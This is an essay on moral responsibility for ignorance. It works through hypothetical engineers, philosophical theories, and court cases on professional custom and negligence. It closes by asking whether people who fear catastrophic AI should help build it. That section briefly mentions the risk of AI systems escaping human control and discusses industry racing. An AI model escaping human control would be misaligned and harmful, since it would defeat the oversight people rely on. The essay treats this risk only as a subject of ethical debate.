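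Levy objects that Potter had no reason, from his own point of view, to act differently. He thought the criticisms were foolish, so it would have been rational for him to ignore them. He doesn't see his vices as vices, and Levy thinks it unreasonable to expect him to correct faults he can't see.

FitzPatrick's paper contains most of an answer. Potter knows how to test an opinion, since he would never base an investment on the word of a single group of analysts with a stake in the outcome, but he doesn't test his moral views this way. FitzPatrick accepts that if Potter lacked even this general knowledge, we would have to look further into his past before blaming him. Levy could still say that knowing how to test investment advice gives Potter no reason he would recognize to test his moral views. Ben has a much smaller inference to make, because he already knows that engineers should read safety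 warnings and he has one on his desk.

Even so, on this account, not everyone who misses a warning is to blame. FitzPatrick mentions Holly Smith's case of a doctor who doesn't know about a side effect because her nurse accidentally threw out the journal supplement that described it. The doctor ought to have known, but it is not her fault that she didn't. If a cleaner had thrown out Ben's warning before he saw it, he would be in the same position as Cy.

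James Montmarquet goes further than FitzPatrick, holding that people directly control how carefully they form their beliefs, so they can be directly to blame for a careless belief as well as for the acts that led to it. Zimmerman replies that taking care is something a person does, while a belief is a state that may or may not result. We can blame Ben without settling this, because he can be at fault for leaving the warning unread even if he is not at fault for the belief it would have corrected.

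### Choosing not to know

People sometimes avoid information because they suspect what they would learn. Aquinas called this affected ignorance, and it is now usually called wilful ignorance. Even if we accept the regress argument, we can blame people for it, since someone who deliberately keeps himself ignorant usually knows that he shouldn't. If Ben had guessed what the warning said and buried it so that he could later say he never saw it, his ignorance would not excuse him.

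Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 that much ignorance about accepted wrongs is affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know something morally important that would be easy to know. In her view, when a culture seems to make its members unable to see a wrong, they may often be choosing not to look. For instance, free people in ancient Greece benefited from slavery, so they had a motive not to examine it too closely.

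Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, replies that having a motive for ignorance doesn't show that someone chose it. Aristotle had every incentive to leave slavery unexamined, yet he did examine it and concluded that some forms were natural. His social position may help explain why, since an aristocrat who never worked alongside slaves would have seen little of what they could do, and slavery itself hid much of the evidence that they deserved better. Benson's stronger example is a man born into slavery who has come to accept it as a fact of life. We can hardly say he chose not to know it was wrong.

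Benson concludes that blame depends on whether we could reasonably have expected the person to find out, not just on whether it was possible. In *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) similarly asks whether the person had a fair opportunity to know. He adds that opportunities come in degrees. A British slaveholder in the nineteenth century was more to blame than one in the eighteenth, because by then a powerful movement against slavery had given him a better chance of seeing that it was wrong.

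Benson and Rudy-Hiller write about moral ignorance, but a person's position can also hide physical dangers. If the test injures people outside the perimeter fence, an engineer who works at a desk inside may never see anyone get hurt, while the guard at the gate regularly does. Moody-Adams's charge would fit the engineer much better if she had turned down the guard's offer to show her his incident log.

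### What the act shows about the person

Harman and Nomy Arpaly reject the regress argument more thoroughly. Like Strawson, they think blame is a response to a person's lack of concern for others, which people can show without believing that they are doing wrong. They therefore deny that moral ignorance excuses as factual ignorance does. On this view, Ada is to blame for endangering a stranger to save a week, whether or not she thinks this is acceptable.

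Arpaly, in *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, holds that people can deserve blame for wrongs they do out of moral ignorance even when the ignorance is "honest", meaning that it doesn't come from self-deception, wishful thinking or some earlier fault. Her example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is stealing from Jim's owner. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he doesn't recognise this as a moral reason. If people can deserve praise while thinking they are doing wrong, they can presumably deserve blame while thinking they are doing right. Paulina Sliwa replies that we praise people for doing the right thing intentionally, and Huck can't do that if he doesn't know what the right thing is.

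The most serious objection to this approach is that it may be unfair. Rudy-Hiller compares it to strict liability in law, because it blames people who had no fair opportunity to do better. He accepts that their acts reflect badly on them, but thinks this is not enough to make them deserve blame. Matthew Talbert, who shares Harman's general view, answers that it is not unfair to blame someone who knowingly and deliberately hurt us, whether or not he believed it was wrong. The two sides are partly talking about different things, as Calhoun and Scanlon were. Their disagreement matters little in Ada's case, because she had a fair opportunity to see that strangers' safety is more important than a week of her time.

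Ben's ignorance is factual, and Arpaly agrees that an honest factual mistake excuses the person who makes it. But she thinks a factual mistake is dishonest if the person wouldn't have made it had they cared enough about the right things. She recalls a man who refused to believe that catcalls upset women because no study had shown it. He would have noticed the evidence around him if he had cared how women felt. If Ben would have opened an envelope about his own pension that afternoon, his ignorance probably reflects how little he cared about people outside the fence. But if he leaves everything unread, including letters about his pension, it may reflect only disorganisation.

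### What Ben was able to notice

People who are disorganised or forget are hard to blame on any of these accounts, since they may have had no doubts and no ill will. George Sher gives the example of Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. This normally takes a few minutes, but she gets caught up in a dispute for hours, forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious. Most people would blame her, although she loves the dog and never thought she was doing anything wrong.

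Sher, Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller explain this by saying that Alessandra had the capacity to remember the dog, nothing serious prevented her from using it, and she ought to have remembered. On their view, blame for an ignorant act need not come from blame for the ignorance or require any awareness, so Ben can be to blame simply because he should have noticed the warning and could have.

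Whether somebody "could have" noticed something is hard to judge. Clarke and Rudy-Hiller look at how the person has done in similar situations. If Ben has read 95 of the last 100 warnings, he clearly can read them. If he has read only five, he may be unable to, or he may not care enough to try, and we can't tell which from his record alone. The test can therefore make it easier to blame a conscientious engineer for missing one warning than to blame an engineer who usually misses them.

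Levy objects that people can't remember things at will. Whether Alessandra remembers the dog is partly chance, and we can't reasonably demand that she be lucky. Rudy-Hiller answers that people have enough control over what they remember and notice for such demands to be reasonable. Sher drops the requirement of control and says that the lapse belongs to Alessandra because it came from her own psychology, including her devotion to her children. But that devotion is a virtue, and it is hard to see why she should deserve blame for a lapse that comes from it.

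Philosophers also disagree about whether to trust the intuition that Alessandra is blameworthy. Levy and Talbert suggest that people see a bad outcome and wrongly infer that she didn't care. Murray and colleagues tested this in 2019 and found evidence against it. Participants based their judgments of responsibility mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much the person cared. The study measured what people think about forgetting, and they could still be wrong.

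### Applying the theories to the three engineers

Whether Ben is blameworthy depends on why he didn't read the warning. If he suspected it might be right, or put it off because safety notices bored him, he is to blame for not knowing. Reading it would have taken an hour, he knew in general that he ought to read such things, and several people could get hurt if he didn't. If he usually reads everything and overlooked this one in a chaotic week, he is clearly to blame only under theories based on capacities, and those theories don't easily explain why he deserves it. Asking what we could reasonably have expected, as FitzPatrick does, seems the best way to judge these cases, and it avoids excusing people just because they never stopped to think.

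The table applies each theory to the original case. It has no separate row for Moody-Adams's argument because people who choose not to know are to blame under almost every theory. The knowledge that a professional role requires could make the demands on Ben stricter.

| Theory | Ada | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regress argument | To blame only if she went ahead while consciously believing that, all things considered, she shouldn't | Not to blame, unless he consciously believed that he ought to read the warning, or his ignorance goes back to some earlier conscious wrong | Not to blame |
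| Unspoken belief is enough | To blame if she believed, even without thinking about it, that the run was wrong | To blame if he believed in the same way that he ought to read the warning | Not to blame |
| Acting under doubt | To blame if she suspected that the risk was too high to impose on a stranger | To blame if he suspected that the warning might be right | Not to blame, as he had no doubts |
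| Epistemic vice | To blame if she knew the run was wrong, or if a vice such as arrogance kept her from seeing it | To blame if laziness, complacency or a similar vice kept him from reading it | Not to blame |
| Quality of will | To blame, even if she thought the risk was acceptable | To blame if he would have read it had he cared more about strangers | Not to blame |
| Unexercised capacities | To blame if she knew, or should and could have known, that the run was wrong | To blame if he was able to notice and read it and nothing serious got in the way | Not to blame |

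## Does it excuse a practitioner that everyone in the field did the same?

Ben can also argue that he worked the way every other engineer in the field did. If nobody else looked into the fast procedure, it seems unfair to fault him for not doing so. He could mean that the habits of so many competent people gave him good reason to think the procedure was safe. Or he could mean that the field decides what an engineer has to know, and that he knew as much as it required.

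The first claim is about evidence. A common practice is sometimes good evidence that it is safe, but how good depends on whether people checked it independently. Suppose an engineer who checks a procedure has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a hidden danger. If ten engineers check it independently, the chance that they all miss the danger is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If one checks it and the other nine copy him, the chance is still 70 per cent. Newcomers in Ben's field learn the fast procedure from their colleagues, so its popularity may show only that engineers copy each other.

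Long use of a practice is weak evidence that it is safe when the harm is fairly rare. If one run in 100 injures someone, an engineer who has made 50 runs has a 60 per cent chance of never having hurt anyone. He would need 299 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one injury. So most engineers could truthfully say that they had never had an accident, while the field as a whole went on injuring people.

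### What others may expect a practitioner to know

The second claim, that the field's standards settle what its members should know, depends on what "should have known" means. In *Should have known* (2015), Sanford Goldberg proposes that a person should have known a fact if she doesn't know it and other people are entitled to have an expectation of her that she could meet only by knowing it. Controversially, he claims that this can be true of someone whose evidence at the time gave her no way of knowing the fact. For example, a pharmacist's customers are entitled to expect her to know which medicines are dangerous together. If a bulletin announced a new interaction last month and she never saw it, she should have known about the interaction, even though nothing in her shop hinted at it.

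Goldberg distinguishes what a practice entitles people to expect from what is merely true of most people in it. Most footballers run fast, but the rules of football don't require speed, so they don't entitle anyone to expect it. Ben's defence confuses the two. Engineers in his field don't read safety warnings, but this is only a fact about how they behave, and it doesn't change what people outside the fence may expect of them.

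But a field can also have official standards that are too low. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* applies Goldberg's idea to a biased professor whose attention goes automatically to his white students, so he doesn't notice when Black students raise their hands. His role entitles the students to expect him to notice. Suppose everyone at his university, including the students, long ago stopped expecting this. If the entitlement came only from what people in the practice expect of one another, he would no longer be failing at anything, which can't be right.

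Goldberg's view allows a better answer, because he thinks expectations can also come from morality in general and must be legitimate whatever their source. The passers-by in the engineers' case never agreed to the field's standards and had no say in them. They may still expect people who run dangerous tests to find out how dangerous the tests are.

A profession can settle some matters for itself. Rocha (2021), in *Professional Responsibility as a Response to Systematic Moral Ambiguity*, argues that professional standards can create duties where a moral problem has several equally permissible solutions and the public legitimately expects everyone to use the same one. Engineers could decide, for example, whether a long blast on the siren means "clear the area" or "all clear". But their agreement can't justify taking a 1 in 100 chance of injuring a stranger to save a week, because going ahead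 and waiting are not equally permissible.

Someone can fail to meet even a legitimate expectation without being to blame. Goldberg separates "should have known" from culpable ignorance, and compares this to Calhoun's distinction between reproach and blameworthiness. In a blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2016) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose education was so poor that she couldn't have known better. The profession might be right to expel her, but he thinks we shouldn't blame her morally.

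Goldberg argues that it can make sense to say people should have known something they had no way of knowing, because "should" often reflects what others rightly expect, and others may rightly expect more than a particular person can deliver. This use is slightly unusual, since "you should have known" is normally an accusation, but it explains a common reaction to Cy. Anyone in charge of a test that can injure outsiders arguably ought to know the injury rate, so we may feel that Cy fell short of what his job requires even though we can't blame him for it.

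### The railwayman who never asked

If a field's standards can be too low, its members may have to question them. MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, asks whether people are to blame when they don't. His example is J, who scheduled trains for a railway. Early in his career J was mildly curious about what the trains carried, but his superiors told him to attend only to his own duties. He got into the habit of not knowing, and kept it when the trains began carrying munitions and taking Jews to extermination camps. He later said, sincerely, "It was not for someone in my position to know."

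A role sometimes permits ignorance. An examiner who awards a prize for the highest marks has to ignore that the winner is arrogant and that the prize will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office who returns a gun to a dangerously paranoid owner isn't excused by the rules of the office. MacIntyre thinks that responsible adults must be able to tell these cases apart. But J had only the standards of his role to judge by, and everyone around him took those to be the best there were. To condemn him, we have to hold him responsible for never having questioned them.

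MacIntyre is willing to do this, but he sees why someone might object. People learn to trust their own judgment against the accepted view by testing it on friends, family and co-workers, and some societies give them few places to do so. In the 1970s he took part in a study of the American electric power industry, where executives gave different answers to much the same questions depending on whether they were speaking as executives, parents or citizens. They could seriously consider reducing overall power consumption as citizens but not as executives, and they seemed unaware of the difference.

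He considers accepting this apparent excuse but rejects it, because he thinks people must actively cooperate to keep a thought out of their working lives. The executives helped to make themselves ignorant, and J did so even more clearly, because he judged his way of life the best and was proud of it.

The argument has the same weakness as Moody-Adams's claim that people choose not to see accepted wrongs. A habit of not asking may take some effort to keep up, but it may also take none, especially if a person learned it young. The case against J doesn't depend on whether his habit took effort, because he had once wondered what was in the trains and his superiors had told him to stop. He therefore knew there was a question they didn't want him to ask, and he could probably have answered it by walking along a platform.

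Nobody ever warned Cy against asking a question, and he could have looked well beyond his role without finding the figure. He would be more like J if his firm had told its engineers not to record injuries outside the fence. MacIntyre advises people to ask what their own society needs them not to know, which is good advice in a firm that gives such an order but less useful in one that has never thought about the matter.

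### What colleagues could have foreseen

Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, also denies that a role cancels the ordinary duties of the person who holds it. There are exceptions, such as defence lawyers, who need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Nobody has the corresponding job in science. Many choices that could lead to harm are details of method that outsiders may never hear about, so if scientists don't think about the consequences, nobody will. They could hand the task to supervisors, but only by giving up much of their freedom to run their own research.

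This suggests Ben could fairly say that safety wasn't his job if his firm had a department that examined every procedure and read every warning, and he had good reason to think it did this properly. He could then rely on the department much as the lawyer relies on the prosecutor. He could not say this if the department existed on the organisation chart but did none of the work.

Douglas accepts that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible only for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen. She thinks it is easier to judge what scientists could have foreseen than what ordinary citizens could have, because scientists work in close communities and their journals are full of discussions of risk. An inquiry can therefore look at what a scientist's colleagues were saying before a dangerous experiment.

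What colleagues say about a danger is a better guide to a practitioner's responsibility than what they do about it. Members of a field can spend years discussing a danger at conferences without changing how they work, and on Douglas's approach those discussions count against anyone who took part in them. But if nobody ever raised the danger, it may have been impossible to discover, or nobody may have bothered to look. To decide which, we need to know how hard it would have been to find.

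### Tugs without radios

Courts have dealt with this question many times. They usually decide who has to pay rather than who deserves blame, but judges have to explain why they accept or reject the defence that everyone did the same.

The best-known American case began in March 1928, when the tugs *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, then ran into a gale off New Jersey. Two barges were lost, but the tugs rescued the crews. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tugs put in at the breakwater, and three of their masters testified that they had heard radio reports. The radios on the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* belonged to the masters, and neither worked properly.

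The two courts that heard the case agreed that the tugs should have had working radios but disagreed about what was customary. The trial judge, in *The T.J. Hooper* (S.D.N.Y. 1931), found that radio use was almost universal, partly because one witness said that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had radios. On appeal, in *The T.J. Hooper* (2d Cir. 1932), Judge Learned Hand found no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, because only one company supplied them and the rest left that to their crews. He held the owner liable anyway. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and some precautions are so important that omitting them is not excused even if everybody omits them.

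The decision did not depend on that passage, though lawyers often quote it. Hand added that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so the court could say that those who carried them were right and the others too slack. The case is therefore stronger authority against people who lag behind their peers than against a field in which everyone makes the same mistake.

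The Second Circuit's ruling does show that someone can be at fault for lacking the means to find something out. The masters didn't know that a gale was coming, but the court held that their tugs should have been able to receive the forecasts, because a radio was cheap and fairly reliable and gave warnings that a crew could get in no other way. However, the ruling was against the company that owned the tugs, and it concerned lost barges and coal, so it shows little about how much the masters themselves deserved blame.

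### Medical custom

English courts have been more willing to let doctors set their own standard. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and he suffered fractures. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would have acted differently.

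This protects doctors from having a jury choose between two schools of medicine, which is sensible where both schools have reasons. Protecting a practice that nobody had thought about would be much less sensible, and in 1997 the House of Lords made clear that the law does not do so. isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* quotes the ruling that a doctor can be liable despite supporting professional opinion if that opinion cannot be shown to be "reasonable or responsible". The experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a logically defensible conclusion. The Lords expected very few practices to fail this test, and the one in *Bolitho* passed, so the health authority won.

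A family doctor lost a case on this ground the following year. CMS's *Expert witness* reports that his patient, Mr Marriott, turned out to have bleeding inside the skull and was left severely disabled. A small chance of a brain haemorrhage can outweigh the trouble of sending someone to hospital. The Court of Appeal held that a judge must check whether experts defending a doctor have considered the comparative risks, and it rejected the doctor's appeal.

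Under the *Bolitho* test, the engineers would have to explain why their field uses the fast procedure. That it saves a week and that they measured the risk at one in a million would be a serious answer, if true, but that they have always used it would not be.

American courts have occasionally gone further and held practitioners negligent even when they followed the standard of their profession. Barbara Helling saw two ophthalmologists in Washington State over nine years, mostly about her contact lenses. When one of them finally tested the pressure in her eyes in 1968, she was 32, had glaucoma, and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the majority of the Supreme Court of Washington accepted that the doctors had followed this standard but still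 held them negligent. Because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, the majority thought the profession should have been giving it to younger patients.

The majority said that the one patient in 25,000 is entitled to the same protection as older patients. That judges the case in hindsight, because doctors would have to test 25,000 people to find her. At three minutes a test, that takes 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks, which is not an unreasonable amount of work to save someone's sight. It is also much less than the 100 weeks of delay that the engineers' safer procedure causes for each injury it prevents. But the actual total is higher, because glaucoma can develop after a clear test, so doctors would have to repeat it.

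The test is also less decisive than the majority thought. *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening* (Campos-Outcalt and Carmichael, 1981) reports that only about one in ten people with raised eye pressure has glaucoma, and that measuring pressure to screen for it is justified only together with a test of the visual field. Doctors would therefore have to examine about nine other people further for every real case, and probably more among the young, who rarely have the disease. Reasonable ophthalmologists could have thought routine testing was not worth it.

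Unlike Ben, the doctors in *Helling* knew the relevant facts. They were aware of the disease, the test and the odds, and weighed them as their colleagues did. Three of the judges were uneasy about calling this negligence. Justice Utter, writing for them, worried that the court seemed to be "imposing a stigma of moral blame" on doctors who had taken all the usual precautions. He would have held them liable without finding fault, because he thought an innocent patient should not bear the loss when a simple test could have prevented it. That is a more convincing reason for the result than the majority's, and it leaves the doctors blameless. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), after the state legislature had passed a statute on the standard of care, the same court held that reasonable prudence could still demand more than professional custom.

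### Research published in Manchuria

European product liability law tries to define when knowledge counts as available. A producer is generally liable for a defective product even if the producer was not careless. According to *The Development Risk Defence of the Consumer Protection Act 1987* (2009), the injured person only has to show that the product "does not provide the safety which a person is entitled to expect". But a 1985 directive lets the producer escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

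The United Kingdom's version instead depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took the country to court in 1995, in Case C-300/95, because it feared that producers would escape liability by pointing to the usual precautions in their industry. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in 1997. According to the summary in *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*, the Court did not think that the wording clearly conflicted with the directive, and the Commission had not shown that British courts would fail to apply the directive properly. But the Court held that the directive's test concerns the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not the safety standards of an industry.

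Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had explained what "accessible" might mean. He compared an American researcher's study in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that didn't circulate outside the region. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that a European manufacturer was as likely to hear of the Chinese study as of the American one. He judged accessibility by where the research came from, what language it was in and how widely the journal circulated. In his view, once one scientist has published a warning in an accessible place, the producer can no longer call the risk unforeseeable, even if all the other experts disagree.

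The example of the Manchurian journal is dated. An engineer can now search foreign journals online and get a rough translation in seconds, so a local journal that puts its articles online is much easier to find than it was in 1997. A competitor's confidential report is as hard to find as ever, and for most purposes is less accessible than anything in the Manchurian journal.

The defence will remain available under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The defence still depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the particular producer knew, although member states may withhold it in some circumstances. The directive also requires a producer that keeps control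 of a product after selling it, for example by sending updates, to take account of what becomes discoverable during that time.

This is a demanding standard for individuals. A large manufacturer can pay people to follow the world's research, and the law may reasonably hold it liable if they miss something. But a single engineer can't read everything, so we shouldn't blame her for every accessible paper she hasn't read.

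### Accessibility, cost and gravity

These cases and arguments suggest that we should ask how accessible the knowledge was, how burdensome the precaution would have been and how grave the risk was. Common practice can be evidence of what people in the field hear about, which precautions are practical for them and what they have good reason to think safe, but it doesn't replace any of these three questions.

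To adapt a standard for companies to individuals, we have to judge how accessible the information was from the person's position. Ed the walker had the map in his backpack, but he had no reason to look for it. Blame depends on whether there was some sign that the information existed, or whether looking for it was a normal part of the job. The burden of finding out is also separate from the burden of acting on the answer, and people often use the second as an excuse for not finding out.

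Ben needed only an hour to read and check the warning on his desk. The week's delay was a bigger burden, but he couldn't decide whether it was worthwhile without knowing what it would achieve. The possible harm was grave. His excuse is weak on all of these points, and the fact that others in the field did the same doesn't strengthen it much, because a warning about a common procedure suggests that the common view may be wrong.

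Ben would be less to blame if the information had been harder to find. Suppose the figure had appeared only in the field's main trade journal. Someone who runs tests that can injure outsiders can fairly be expected to keep up with that journal, or to make sure a colleague does, even if most engineers don't. If the figure had appeared only in a foreign journal, Ben would have needed a reason to search for it, such as a rumour or an unexplained accident at another firm. Without one, it would be harsh to blame him. How much an engineer should read also depends on the gravity of the risk, so one whose test could at worst blow a fuse would not be at fault for leaving the trade journal unread.

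Cy has a good excuse, mainly because no warning could have reached him and he couldn't have learned the figure from his own experience without making hundreds of runs. The fact that everyone did the same adds only a little. His excuse would be slightly weaker if he were the only engineer in the world who used the procedure, since a person who works in an unusual way has more reason to check whether it is safe.

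Custom may still reduce Ben's blame a little. In an office where everyone treats safety warnings as paperwork, leaving one unread shows less indifference to strangers than it would in an office where everyone reads them. But the engineers around him who left the same warning unread for the same reasons are as much to blame as he is. If his firm dismissed only him, he could fairly complain of being singled out, but he would still deserve some blame.

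## Is a practitioner who knows of the danger more to blame than peers who do not?

Ada can't appeal to custom as Ben does, because she had measured the risk. She could infer from the fast procedure's popularity only that other engineers were endangering people too.

### What knowledge adds to blame

If both engineers owe strangers some protection, Ada was better placed to provide it because she already knew what to change, what the change would cost and how many injuries it would prevent. Ben would have had to find this out first. We can also infer more about Ada from her choice than about Ben from his failure to read a warning, and her choice makes her reckless, while he is at most negligent.

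Negligence law also takes account of what a person knows. Under Section 12 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, superior skill or knowledge is one of the circumstances to consider in judging whether someone took reasonable care. A jury would therefore ask what a careful person who had measured a 1 in 100 risk would have done, and would give much less weight to the habits of the average engineer.

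The rule covers skill as well as knowledge, which could matter for Ben. Suppose he had written his doctoral thesis on this kind of accident. He still wouldn't have known the figure, but he might have seen from the layout of the test that something was wrong. We could expect him to notice what a colleague without his training would miss. His failure to notice would therefore be harder to forgive, though his expertise wouldn't make him reckless.

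We think worse of Ada than of her colleagues because she didn't switch to the safer procedure after measuring the risk. This may seem unfair, since only she took the trouble to measure it, but we don't blame her for measuring. If she had then switched, she would deserve credit that neither Ben nor Cy could claim.

Knowledge raises blame only as far as the person can act on it. An apprentice who has seen the figure but has no say over the procedure can resign, or he can refuse to take part or report the danger and risk losing his job. He is more to blame than an apprentice who has not seen it, but less than Ada, who could have chosen the safer procedure herself.

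### Would a less careful engineer take her place?

Now suppose Ada's firm refuses to accept a week's delay on every run, so she can't use the safer procedure. She can still tighten the fast procedure enough to cut the risk of injury on each run from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Over the 200 runs the firm plans, the expected number of injuries is 0.8 if she stays and 2 if she resigns and somebody like Cy takes over. She can say that because she knows the work is dangerous, she shouldn't leave it to someone who doesn't.

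However, a skilled engineer often makes the work faster as well as safer. If Ada's skill lets the firm make 600 runs in the same time, the expected number of injuries is 2.4, which is more than her successor would cause, even though each run is safer. The break-even point is 500 runs, so her defence fails if she speeds the firm up by more than a factor of 2.5.

Her responsibility for the extra 400 runs is debatable. If the firm would have made them anyway a few years later, still with a 1 per cent injury rate, then the full 600 would injure 6 people without her but only 2.4 with her. If nobody would otherwise have made them, she is responsible for the extra injuries. The hardest case is where she only brings the runs forward, but someone might have found a cheaper way to make the test safe if the firm had waited.

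The defence also depends on the firm replacing her. With 200 runs, leaving is the better choice if the chance of a replacement is below 40 per cent, because a successor would be expected to cause 2 injuries, and 40 per cent of 2 is 0.8, the number expected if she stays. A post that needs rare skills may stay empty for some time, and firms sometimes reconsider after a resignation. With 600 runs, staying does more harm even if a successor is certain.

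The defence also leaves out options other than resigning or carrying on as before. Ada may be able to stay but refuse the most dangerous runs, or make trouble until the firm accepts the delay. In the original case she could have used the safer procedure, so it doesn't help her that a successor would have used the fast one.

If the defence works, Ada was right to stay and needs no excuse. If she has the figures wrong, staying may have been wrong, and whether she has an excuse depends on why she made the mistake. Someone whose salary depends on believing that her successor would be worse has a strong motive to believe it, so she should ask somebody without that motive to check her figures.

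### Can she reduce the harm and still be complicit?

Some philosophers would hold Ada partly responsible even if fewer people would be injured if she stayed. Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought that this doesn't settle what George should do, because it matters to George whether he is the one who does the work. Likewise, the fact that Ada's successor would cause more injuries doesn't settle whether she should stay, because if she does, she will cause injuries herself.

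Christopher Kutz, in his work on complicity, argues that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it even if their own contribution made no difference. The crew of one bomber in a raid on a city can't clear themselves by pointing out that the city would have burned without them. If they could, so could every other crew, and nobody would be accountable for the raid.

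The best reply appeals to what the people outside the fence would want. Before the 200 runs begin, none of them knows who will get hurt, and each faces 60 per cent less risk with Ada in charge. If the firm will go ahead regardless, they all have a reason to ask her to stay, and it would be odd to say that she wrongs them by staying. A passer-by whom she injures may still feel that he has a complaint, since he might have walked past her successor's test unharmed. But she can tell him that her choice gave him the best chance of avoiding injury.

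This is a convincing defence of staying, but it doesn't justify everything she does afterwards. The same people would ask her to keep pressing for the safer procedure and to record every injury, and they would want her to leave if she was about to triple the number of runs. She also owes the people she injures more than a bystander would, starting with an honest account of what happened.

The reply doesn't help people who don't improve the outcome. J, the railwayman who never asked what his trains carried, could have said that another clerk would have drawn up the same timetable. He would probably have been right, but his doing the job instead of that clerk made the outcome no less terrible.

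When people believe that others would do the work if they refused, their belief can also make this true. Suppose that only three engineers in the country can run the test, and each stays in her job because she expects the other two to take over her work. If all three refused, the testing would stop. Each is right that refusing alone would achieve little, but that is a reason to talk to the others before concluding that nothing can be done.

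### People who think AI is dangerous and build it anyway

People have argued for years about whether those who think advanced AI could be catastrophic should help build it. Such people know less than Ada does, because nobody has measured how likely a highly capable AI system is to escape human control with disastrous results, and informed people give very different estimates. But a developer who believes the danger is serious can't claim he was unaware of it.

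The fullest recent defence comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be "reckless". Anthropic has tried to find a middle way, which he calls a "race to the top", by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. He also thinks safety researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023, when he saw little point in slowing down.

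In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, Amodei (2026) writes that by developing safeguards that others can copy and publishing what it learns about the risks, his company, Anthropic, could "reduce the overall risk from AI compared to what it would be" if it didn't exist. For example, when someone joins because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

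Employees can make a simpler version of the argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its models. He considered the risks to humanity substantial and favoured restraint in building more capable systems, but he thought, with some uncertainty, that he might be able to do the most for safety there. People in his position can also argue that an insider sees what the company is doing, can persuade colleagues who would never read a critic's essay, and can raise the alarm if the company does something outrageous.

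Critics reply that a company like Anthropic adds a competitor to the race rather than replacing one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this leads other companies to join both races. He considers Anthropic's own "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes the second admission as a reason not to lead.

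Other critics object that safety staff improve a company's reputation. Their presence reassures regulators and customers and attracts idealistic engineers, who then work on making the models more capable. On this view, the careful employee is like an Ada whose good name helps the firm hire the people who triple its runs. Critics also ask what gives a private company the right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it, however good its intentions. They would want overwhelming evidence that the public benefits, as judged by people with no stake in the company.

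Suppose Ada's firm has two rivals and, if she left, each of the three firms would make 200 runs with a 1 per cent risk of injury per run. The table shows the expected number of injuries if she stays, depending on whether her presence makes everyone work faster and whether the rivals copy her improvements.

| What happens | Ada's firm | Two rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada leaves and nothing else changes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
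| Ada stays, 200 runs at each firm, no rival copies her | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Ada stays, 400 runs at each firm, no rival copies her | 1.6 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Ada stays, 400 runs at each firm, one rival copies her | 1.6 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Ada stays, 400 runs at each firm, both rivals copy her | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Amodei in effect expects something like the last row, and his critics expect one of the two rows above it. Neither side can support its expectation with a measurement, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without Anthropic. The table also favours the defence, because it is based on the assumption that any firm can make its work 60 per cent safer by copying a known method. Mowshowitz doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough to make far more capable systems safe.

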